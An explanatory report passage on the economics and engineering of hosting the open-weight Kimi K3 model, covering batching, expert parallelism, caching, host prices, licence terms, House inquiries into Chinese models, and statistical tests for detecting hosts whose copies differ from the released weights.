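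Long conversations also limit the gain from batching, because the GPUs can share a weight among users but have to read each conversation's cache separately. For a conversation of 142,000 tokens, they read about 4 gigabytes of cache for every new token, even if they hold only one copy of the cache between them. At a batch of 256, this is not far below each token's share of the weights read, which is 6 gigabytes. At a batch of 4,096, it is about ten times that share. Unless the conversations are short, going from one user to several therefore saves far more than going from hundreds to thousands.

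### Spreading the experts over many GPUs

A batch of thousands needs more memory than one server has. Hosts therefore spread the experts over many GPUs, which is called expert parallelism. Each GPU holds a few experts from every layer. It sends each of its tokens to the GPUs that hold the experts selected for it, and those GPUs send the results back.

For a rough estimate of how much memory this can free, suppose the model runs on 64 GPUs of 288 gigabytes each. Each GPU would hold 14 of the 896 experts in every layer, or about 23 gigabytes. If each also kept its own copy of all the other weights, another 111 gigabytes, about 154 gigabytes would remain. A conversation of 142,000 tokens needs a little over 4 gigabytes when one GPU holds its whole cache, so each GPU would have room for about 36 of them. The eight-GPU B300 server has room for 23 such conversations, or only about three per GPU.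 Duplicating the weights reduces the benefit, since each GPU has to read its own copy and can spread that work over only its own conversations.

Expert parallelism depends on fast connections. A standard server joins eight GPUs with NVIDIA's NVLink, and larger groups have to use slower networks between servers. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) attributes much of the advantage of NVIDIA's newer rack-sized systems to direct connections among 72 GPUs, at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. Moonshot gives the same reason for recommending 64 or more accelerators, saying that inference becomes more efficient when more of them share a fast connection.

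K3 also reduces the traffic by compressing each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to its experts. SemiAnalysis points out that this let Moonshot double the number of experts per token, from 8 in the earlier Kimi K2 to 16, without sending more data. Still, vLLM warns that network speed can limit how quickly each user gets a reply when a host spreads the experts widely.

Hosts can also make better use of a single group of eight GPUs by dividing the cache, so that each GPU stores the keys and values for an eighth of the tokens in every conversation instead of for all of them. In a test by LMSYS on eight GB300s, this raised the cache's capacity from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million. When LMSYS replayed real coding sessions, throughput collapsed at 16 sessions with the duplicated cache but was still rising at 48 with the divided one, where it reached 541 tokens a second. That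 is almost five times what a lone user gets from the same number of GPUs, but it averages only about 11 tokens a second per session.

### Separating the two phases

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share GPUs. A long prompt can occupy the GPUs while other users wait for the next token of their replies. Large hosts therefore often run the two phases on separate groups of GPUs. The prefill group processes the prompt and sends the resulting cache over the network to the decode group, which generates the reply. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how Moonshot's own service does this.

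Separating prefill from decode also lets a host arrange each group of GPUs to suit its work. For prefill, LMSYS gave each of eight GPUs about 12 of K3's layers and passed the prompt through the GPUs in pieces, so they could work on different pieces at the same time. This removed most of the waiting between GPUs and raised prefill capacity by 45 to 72% compared with spreading every layer over all eight. One prefill group could then supply several decode groups.

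The host can choose the ratio of prefill groups to decode groups to suit its customers. LMSYS got its highest throughput, 2,633 tokens a second per GPU, counting both input and output, with two prefill groups and two decode groups. One prefill group with four decode groups processed fewer tokens in total but gave each user more than 86 tokens a second.

Even the smallest such setup needs one group of GPUs for each phase, or 16 GPUs in total in LMSYS's arrangement. A smaller host can still serve K3 on one or two servers. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a host's account of setting up the model, describes an early configuration that gave each user 50 to 64 tokens a second but had room for only two sessions per pair of servers. Umans called it "a lab result, not a product" and then tested setups based on separating the phases.

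### Reusing work on repeated text

Applications resend the whole conversation at every turn, so a host has already processed much of the text it receives. With prefix caching, the host keeps the cache after finishing a reply. When a new request begins with the same text, the host processes only what comes after it.

K3 makes this harder than usual. The keys and values of the 24 conventional layers remain valid for any opening part of a text. The other 69 layers overwrite their summaries with every token, and a server can't run them backwards to recover an earlier state, so it has to save copies as it goes. A copy for every token would take far too much memory, so vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt, where the next turn is likely to resume. It can also save copies at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens, and at the end of any opening that appears a second time.

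The saving is large because coding agents send so much repeated text. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for input it finds in its cache, a tenth of its price for new input, and reports that more than 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache. At Moonshot's prices, a request with 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, the medians in SemiAnalysis's recordings, costs about 43 cents if none of the input is cached and about 9 cents if 90% is.

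Umans similarly measured 89.7% reuse when it replayed recorded agent traffic. But a host gets these rates only if it has room to keep the old conversations. In SemiAnalysis's test on one B300 server, the cache could in theory have supplied 95% of the input, but it supplied less than 10% once more than eight sessions were running and the memory overflowed. Hosts can move older caches to ordinary server memory or disks, which hold more but take longer to read.

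Customers can benefit from one another's caches if their requests begin with the same text, such as a popular application's standing instructions, but this sharing carries a privacy risk.

### Batch size and the speed each user gets

A larger batch makes each token cheaper but each user's reply slower, because every step has more work to do. The host has to decide where to stop. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures this trade-off on real hardware using its recorded coding sessions. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives these results from August 2026:

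| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Throughput per GPU (tokens per second) | GPU cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | $0.08 |
| 50 | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| 75 | 4,650 | $0.14 |
| 100 | 4,051 | $0.15 |
| 150 | 2,075 | $0.30 |
| 200 | 2,027 | $0.31 |

A user who wants 200 tokens a second costs the host almost four times as much as one who accepts 30. The cost rises unevenly with speed. Going from 75 to 100 tokens a second adds hardly anything, while going from 100 to 150 doubles the cost, probably because the best available configuration changes between those speeds.

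The throughput and cost figures count both input and output tokens, and these sessions have about 320 input tokens for every output token, so the figures are not comparable with the $15 per million that Moonshot charges for output alone. At $0.10 per million, the median request costs at most about 1.4 cents in GPU time, compared with the 9 cents that Moonshot would charge. The 1.4 cents assumes GPUs that cost $2.26 an hour and are never idle, and it excludes staff, failures and the host's other expenses. The page's figures also warrant some caution, because it lists the fastest time per output token as 0.0 milliseconds, which is impossible and suggests an error in units or rounding.

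The choice of hardware matters about as much as the choice of speed. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares five systems at 50 tokens a second per user:

| System | Throughput per GPU (tokens per second) | GPU cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, 72-GPU rack | 8,047 | $0.08 |
| B300 | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| GB200, 72-GPU rack | 4,579 | $0.11 |
| B200 | 3,976 | $0.12 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,622 | $0.26 |

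The GB300 and B300 are from the same generation and have equal memory, but the GB300s in the rack processed 32% more tokens each. That fits the argument for connecting more GPUs directly, although the rack also ran extra software that may account for part of the lead. The MI355X has as much memory as either but was much slower, so having room for the model doesn't guarantee a low cost. Software may explain some of that gap too, since vLLM was still tuning K3 for AMD's chips when the weights came out.

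Older GPUs do far worse. An earlier August comparison, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, lists the H200 at 70 tokens a second per GPU and $4.85 per million tokens. The speed per GPU is listed as 70 at every user speed, which suggests it is based on very few measurements, but the difference is too large for that to change the conclusion. A host with many H200s can run K3, but it can't compete on price with one that has GB300s.

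### DeepSeek's figures from 2025

Hosts rarely publish what they earn from serving a model, but on 1 March 2025 DeepSeek described how it served its V3 and R1 models and calculated a theoretical profit of 545% over cost. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported that the system relied on expert parallelism across many servers, which allowed much larger batches.

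Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, DeepSeek processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from its cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Each server had eight H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market. During decode, a server generated about 14,800 tokens a second in total, while each user received 20 to 22 a second. That works out at about 700 replies in progress on each server.

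Batches of that size were possible partly because conversations were short. The average output token had 4,989 tokens before it, while SemiAnalysis's median request had 142,000 input tokens. A host that serves coding agents in 2026 can fit far fewer conversations into the same memory, and depends much more on prefix caching to keep its costs down.

DeepSeek used an average of 227 servers over the day, with a peak of 278. At $2 per GPU per hour, they cost $87,072 for the day. If every token had sold at R1's price, revenue would have been $562,027. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1 and only some of its services charged users. The calculation also left out all costs other than the GPUs. It showed that a host with enough traffic could make a large margin on each token, even at prices that were then very low. A customer with the same hardware and only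 a few users would have had the same daily bill but produced far fewer tokens.

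## Who hosts these models, and what do the licences allow?

Companies that host open-weight models range from start-ups that do little else to Amazon and Microsoft. On 5 October 2026, MapleHill Labs' *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 "providers" of K3. Some companies appeared more than once, so there were 21 in all, including K3's developer, Moonshot. Many developers let anyone sell access to their models without paying them, but Moonshot and Meta now require hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to reach an agreement with them first.

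### Kinds of host

Specialist hosts, such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and DeepInfra, mainly run other companies' models. They compete on price and speed and add new models quickly. Seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, and most charged the same as Moonshot, according to Willison (2026).

The large clouds sell models alongside storage, databases and other services. Outlook Business describes these clouds as the main route by which companies like Moonshot reach business customers. A business that already uses Microsoft's cloud can add a model without taking on a new supplier. TechNode reports that Microsoft Foundry offers more than 20 open models that Fireworks runs, with Microsoft handling the purchase and the bill. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Metro Libre reported. The model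 costs 15% more through Microsoft's own listing and about 3% more through Fireworks on Foundry.

Telecom and network companies have also become hosts. On 28 July, the day after Moonshot released K3's weights, Telnyx (2026), which sells voice and messaging services to software developers, announced a K3 service on its own GPUs at 10% below Moonshot's price. Akamai, best known for delivering website content, is entering the same business. Such companies already have networks and business customers, and open-weight models let them sell AI services without training their own models.

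Routers such as OpenRouter also influence which hosts get requests. A small host with no sales staff can start receiving them as soon as a router lists it.

### What hosts charged for Kimi K3 in October 2026

The table shows nine of the 26 listings from 5 October. Prices are per million tokens.

| Listing | New input | Cached input | Output | Tokens per second | Stated number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
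| Relace | $0.65 | $0.45 | $13.00 | 150 | 4-bit (FP4) |
| InferenceNet | $0.67 | $0.22 | $14.00 | 7 | 4-bit (FP4) |
| Decart | $1.80 | $0.18 | $9.00 | No figure | 4-bit (MXFP4) |
| Together AI | $2.70 | $0.27 | $13.50 | No figure | None |
| DeepInfra | $2.85 | $0.285 | $14.25 | 74 | 4-bit (MXFP4) |
| Amazon Bedrock | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | No figure | None |
| Moonshot | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | 43 | 4-bit (MXFP4) |
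| Parasail | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | 235 | 4-bit (FP4) |
| Fireworks (US) | $4.50 | $0.45 | $22.50 | No figure | None |

Fourteen listings were cheaper than Moonshot for new input, eight matched its price and four were more expensive. The page advertised a best price of $0.652 for input and $9.00 for output from Relace, but this paired Relace's input price with Decart's output price, and no host offered both.

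The cheapest host depends on the kind of request. A request with 20,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 2.6 cents at Relace and 7.5 cents at Moonshot. But Relace charges 50% more than Moonshot for cached input, which makes up most of a coding agent's traffic. A request with 142,000 input tokens (90% cached) and 444 output tokens would cost 7.3 cents at Relace and 8.8 cents at Moonshot. InferenceNet would charge 4.4 cents, but its median wait before the first token was 58 seconds.

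Parasail charged the same as Moonshot and was more than five times as fast. The speeds are medians over three weeks, measured through OpenRouter with prompts of about 10,000 tokens and replies of about 200. At Parasail's speed, a 200-token reply takes less than a second, so the figure is weak evidence of how the service performs on long replies. MapleHill Labs had no speed data for 14 of the 26 listings, including all of those from Fireworks.

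Half of the listings gave no number format. Five, including Moonshot's own, gave MXFP4, the 4-bit format used for most of K3's published weights. Six gave only "fp4", which could mean the same format or a different 4-bit one, and two gave an 8-bit format. Customers therefore can't confirm from most of these listings that a host uses the same arithmetic as Moonshot.

### How much use the hosts get

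In August 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about 1,200 trillion a month, or 12 times OpenRouter's volume. It is also twice the end-of-March volume of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The OpenAI figure is about five months older, however, and excludes ChatGPT. If Fireworks counts cached input, much of its total could be repeated text.

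OpenRouter's data covers many hosts but only customers who use a router. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens requested from America through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The open-weight share of the whole market could be lower, because many customers of closed models buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. However, a congressional report that Uren describes argues that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run them on private infrastructure.

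A large share of tokens can also bring in a small share of revenue. Fortune (2026) lists the price of a million output tokens as $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, $4.40 for GLM-5.2, $15 for K3 and $50 for Claude Fable. If open-weight models had 60% of output tokens, all sold at GLM-5.2's price, and closed models had the rest, all sold at Fable's, open-weight models would account for about 12% of revenue. At K3's price, they would account for about 31%. Actual traffic includes cheaper closed models and far more input than output, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

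None of these measures includes private use. If a bank downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own servers, no host counts the tokens or charges for them. Hugging Face can count the download, but one download may serve a single experiment or a whole company.

### MIT and Apache licences

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the software as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which also grants rights to relevant patents. Under Apache 2.0, anyone who passes on modified files must state that they changed them.

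A host has almost no obligations under either licence, because the obligations apply mainly to distributing copies of the model. A host keeps the weights on its own machines and sends customers only the model's output, which it can sell at any price without paying the developer.

Apache 2.0 and MIT are the most common licences for downloadable models. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 223 were under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Another 75 had no explicit licence, which leaves a host without clear permission to use them.

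Standard open-source licences also make it hard for a developer to forbid particular uses. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative doesn't approve licences that exclude any field of work. Some developers publish a separate acceptable-use policy, but Chae and colleagues counted one for only 106 of the 500 models. They left out Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users had no real notice of, so Alibaba would probably struggle to enforce that policy against a host that took Qwen under Apache 2.0.

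### Kimi K3's licence

Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition. A company had to display "Kimi K2" prominently in any commercial product that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The K3 licence keeps that rule, with the new name, and adds a condition for hosts.

The new condition applies to any business that sells "Model as a Service", which Moonshot AI defines as giving others access to inference or fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If the business and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue in any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Revenue from any source counts, so a telecom company that earns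 $50 million a year from phone calls would need an agreement before selling access to K3.

The licence exempts several other uses:

| Use of K3 | Separate agreement | Duty to display the name |
|---|---|---|
| Host with yearly revenue of $20 million or less | No | Only above 100 million monthly users |
| Host with higher revenue | Yes | Above either size limit |
| Router that only relays requests to other companies' copies | No | Above either size limit, unless the copy belongs to Moonshot or a certified partner |
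| Finished product, such as a coding assistant, on the maker's own copy of K3 | No | Above either size limit |
| The same product using K3 through Moonshot or a certified partner | No | No |
| A company's internal use | No | No |

The licence allows people to use K3 for any lawful purpose. Its special conditions concern money and attribution.

Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the $20 million threshold "comically low" and expect nearly every cloud platform that resells models to exceed it. A newcomer could still stay below it, since a 64-GPU cluster costs about $1.3 million a year at the $2.26 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis assumed.

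Moonshot needs other hosts because it lacks the computing power to meet demand, and it had to pause new sign-ups after announcing K3. It also gains from publishing weights. Webster and Xu say that the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot switched to open weights. But under the old terms, other hosts could keep all the revenue they earned from its models. The new agreements let Moonshot collect a share of that revenue, though they give US authorities a business relationship to regulate.

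In August 2026, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3 revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' sources cited in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The companies had not reached an agreement at that point. By 5 October Amazon was selling K3 on Bedrock, and Microsoft later listed K3.1 Pro in its catalogue. Both companies are far above the threshold, so they have presumably reached agreements with Moonshot, directly or through a certified partner.

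A host could afford to give Moonshot 30% of its revenue if its machines were busy. The coding request that costs 8.8 cents at Moonshot's prices needs at most about 1.4 cents of GPU time on efficient, fully used hardware. Moonshot's share would be about 2.6 cents, leaving almost 5 cents for staff, idle time, other expenses and profit. A host that charged a third less than Moonshot would have less than 3 cents left for these.

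Both conditions also apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre reports the same $20 million threshold for companies that offer the model as a service, and the same size limits for displaying its name. Because each licence covers one release, a host that rejects the new terms can keep serving older Kimi models under their original licences.

Meta, an American developer, has adopted a similar rule for Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. A business that has earned more than $20 million over the past 12 months, counting its affiliates, must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek, by contrast, lets hosts of any size sell its models without an agreement.

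Developers may not be able to enforce such terms against a host that ignores them. Standard software licences rely on copyright, and Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify for it because copyright requires a human author. No court has settled the question. A signed agreement gives Moonshot a firmer basis for enforcement because it doesn't depend on copyright alone.

### Three American companies that use Chinese models

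In April 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China began investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and published their report on 20 November. The three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the cases show how companies adopt the models but not how many do.

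Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US service providers' machines. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises support cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" by comparison.

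DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, wrote in July that the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, Fortune reported. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all inputs to and outputs from such models as untrusted. It also checks the model files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A matching hash confirms that DoorDash has the files it meant to use, but doesn't rule out flaws introduced during the developer's training.

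According to the committees, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. This was possible because the older licences let American hosts serve Qwen or Kimi K2.6 without a deal with the developer. A K3 customer could still deal only with an American host, but the host might pass part of the payment to Moonshot under their agreement.

Anysphere trained its coding model, Composer 2, on top of Kimi K2.5. When it released Composer 2, it compared the model with the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it disclosed the use of Kimi only later, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, has since told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because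 of geopolitical risk.

### Why a model's origin is hard to trace

A programmer who used Composer 2 before the disclosure saw Anysphere's name and received text from its service, with no weights to inspect. Anysphere's bills would not have mentioned Moonshot either. The House committees make a similar point about the wider market, where a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that other companies then use in their own.

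Licences do little to ensure that hosted services and products name the original model. MIT and Apache 2.0 require notices to accompany copies of the model, but a hosted service's customers never receive a copy. Moonshot's naming rule applies to finished products, but only very large ones. K3's licence waives the rule for products that use the model through a certified partner, so a large company can avoid naming K3 by choosing one as its host.

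Chae and colleagues found that the documents developers publish with a model rarely disclose in a standard way which other models helped to shape it. According to Fortune, for example, the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. Data from one model can influence another's behaviour even if the two share no weights, so comparing the weights of Inkling and Kimi might not reveal the connection.

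## Does a hosted copy behave like the model that was released?

A hosted copy usually behaves much like the released model, but some copies make far more mistakes than the developer's own service, especially when the model has to operate other software. Where engineers have traced the cause, they have mostly found faulty software around the weights rather than a host secretly cutting costs. A few hundred test requests can expose a large difference, but small or occasional differences are hard to prove without access to the host's systems.

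### How two copies of the same weights can differ

Quantising a model means rounding each weight to one of far fewer values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. The rounding slightly changes the next-token probabilities in every reply. Moonshot published most of Kimi K3 at four bits, so a host that runs those files unchanged loses no precision. The two listings that gave an 8-bit format for K3 in October can't offer more precise weights, because the published files don't contain the extra precision. But a 4-bit copy of a model published at 16 bits differs from the released model.

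A host can also compress the KV cache, the record of the conversation that the model works from. vLLM's setup guide for K3 includes a configuration with an 8-bit cache. This compression leaves the weights unchanged but makes the record less exact.

Other differences come from the software that turns a conversation into tokens and processes the model's output. A chat model reads a conversation as one stream of tokens, and the chat template adds markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. If the host's template omits or misplaces a marker, the model receives a prompt in a format it wasn't trained on. A parser then separates the output into the reasoning, the answer and any tool calls. A faulty parser can discard a valid tool call.

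Hosts also set different limits on text length. On 5 October, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* listed a context limit (the most text the model can handle at once) of 1.05 million tokens for almost every K3 service, but only 250,000 for InferenceNet's fast one. Limits on reply length can be more harmful, because a reasoning model may reach the limit before it gives its answer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that gpt-oss-120B needed more than 32,000 tokens for a set of science questions, and that some hosts didn't allow that many. Others cut replies off below the limit they advertised.

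Hosts also choose default sampling settings. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set amount. When users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot traced many of these scores to wrong settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering.

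Finally, a host can silently answer with another model, such as a smaller one from the same family, and keep the difference in cost.

### How Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls

Moonshot tests other hosts with a program called K2-Vendor-Verifier. The program sends a host Moonshot's own set of prompts and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports the results of running the program on a copy of Kimi K2 served with vLLM. From 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The vLLM copy produced 248, of which 218 were valid.

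The weights were fine. Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed the chat template only the settings that the template declared, and K2's template hadn't declared the one that adds this marker. Without it, the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as stray code. And when the model labelled a tool call "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", the parser crashed and discarded the call.

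After repairs to the template, the copy attempted 1,325 calls and got 1,007 right, or 76%. (The post's text gives 971 valid calls, perhaps from another run.) In many of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but wasn't available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model generate only the names of available tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

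So the test compared hosts with the released model plus Moonshot's own software, which corrected the labels of earlier tool calls before they reached the model. A host could run the published weights perfectly and still do worse, because part of the reliability customers associate with Kimi K2 came from that software, which Moonshot hadn't released with the model.

### Variation that comes from rounding

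Even a faithful host gives different replies to the same request. Random sampling explains most of this, but the differences persist at a temperature of zero, when the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes them mainly to changes in batch size.

Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. GPU programs may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server. The effect on each probability is normally tiny. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

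This variation isn't biased towards worse tokens, so it should average out over many requests, whereas a broken template or a coarser copy of the weights affects every request in the same way.

The most obvious test, comparing individual replies word for word, does not work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two small models, with random sampling turned off. The hosts' replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. A useful test has to compare how often a given outcome occurs across many replies.

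### Counting faults

Suppose a customer sends the same kind of tool-using request to a reference service and to a cheaper host, 500 times each. The reference makes faulty calls in 2% of trials (10 faults) and the host in 6% (30 faults). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance if the customer repeated the test, is:

√(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.06 × 0.94/500) ≈ 0.0123

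The observed difference of 0.04 is about 3.2 standard errors. If the two services were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur only about 0.1% of the time.

With 50 trials each, the same rates mean that the reference makes one fault and the host makes three. The standard error grows to 0.039, about as large as the difference itself. A host exactly as good as the reference would make three or more faults in 50 trials about 8% of the time. A host with a true fault rate of 6% would make at most one fault about 19% of the time, and so look as good as the reference. The customer needs about 370 trials each of the host and the reference for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

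The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so repeating a few prompts hundreds of times isn't enough. Both services also need the same settings and tool definitions. A customer who tests 20 good hosts at the 5% threshold should expect one to fail by chance.

### Comparing whole replies

Counting faults works only when a program can recognise a fault. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for any kind of text. The customer sends the same prompts to a host and to a reference copy and collects several replies to each. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that both copies give every possible reply y to a prompt x with the same probability:

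P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

Here P is the reference and Q the host. There are far too many possible replies to estimate each probability separately, so the test measures a distance between the two groups of replies. It scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

D = (average similarity within the reference's replies) + (average similarity within the host's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference reply and a host reply)

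If both copies behave alike, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If the averages are 10, 12 and 8, D is 10 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the customer pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a D of 6 or more, the customer rejects the null hypothesis.

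In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, so ordinary 16-bit serving didn't count against a host. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while every endpoint from Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.

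These results are too old to guide a choice of host now, and a failed test doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's copy of the smallest model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but that doesn't prove Perplexity had swapped the model or that the replies were worse. On a coding benchmark, distance from the original accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

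### Detecting a swapped model

A host can hide a substitution from such tests in several ways, such as using the cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of replies from an 8-bit copy with 80% from the original, the test rejected the mixture hardly more often than it would reject an honest host. On smaller models, the test caught the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from that copy, a much poorer result than in the 2024 simulations.

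Other methods that look only at text did no better. Classifiers trained to tell 8-bit copies from originals were right 49 to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Asking a model what it is may reveal its family, but not its size or precision, and a host can add a hidden instruction for the model to give another name. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

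Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, give stronger evidence because they are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But three of the eight companies in the study that offered open models didn't provide log probabilities in March 2025. Hardware that certifies which weights it is running would offer better proof, if hosts adopted it.

Work from 2026 has tried to distinguish model substitution from a host's legitimate choices. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest host may use its own temperature, repetition penalties or default instructions, so failing to match one reference set-up shouldn't count as cheating. Its auditor runs the genuine model on the text the host returned and calculates how probable that text would have been. The auditor needs hardware that can run the model, but no cooperation from the host.

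*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 78% of swaps to a different base model and only 8% of small changes in temperature. But the audit also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between minimal and high reasoning effort, so a customer would have to rule out a change in reasoning effort before accusing a host of swapping the model.

The clearest evidence of false labelling concerns unofficial services that claim to sell access to closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to three of these "shadow APIs" and found that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave replies statistically different from the official ones on two benchmarks. A separate fingerprinting method gave consistent results. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, since the test covers only the prompts tried. Some services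 show only a summary of the model's reasoning, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using those summaries to detect a substituted model.

### What developers, hosts and routers do about it

Moonshot AI has said publicly that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across hosts. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents a test for choosing a host on more than price and speed. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it gains when other hosts score badly, but it has published the test for others to run.

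With Kimi K2.6, the company released a broader version, which Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes. A host must first show that it enforces the right sampling settings. Five benchmarks follow:

| Benchmark | What it checks | Score on Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Basic image handling, in five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Preparation of varied images | 78.8 |
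| AIME 2025 | Long mathematical reasoning | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Whether the model calls tools at the right time and in the right form | Published separately |
| SWE-Bench | Complete coding tasks | Not given; test not released |

The mathematics test allows replies up to 98,304 tokens because short benchmarks can miss cache faults and damage from quantisation. The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each. That is manageable for a host but a lot for a customer who wants to check a supplier every week.

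Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models. Five days before Moonshot released K3's weights, vLLM (2026) reported that selected partners had already begun testing their deployments. K3 needed this preparation because it replaces the usual template with a program that builds the sequence of tokens directly. vLLM had to reproduce that program and write a matching parser for the output.

OpenRouter continuously checks hosts' speed, tool calls and benchmark results. Since March 2026, it has preferentially sent requests that include tools to hosts without unusually poor results on these measures. It recalculates the ranking about every five minutes. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that the share of faulty tool calls fell from about 8% to about 1% for two of Z.ai's GLM models, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120B. These figures cover only the first two days or so after the change.

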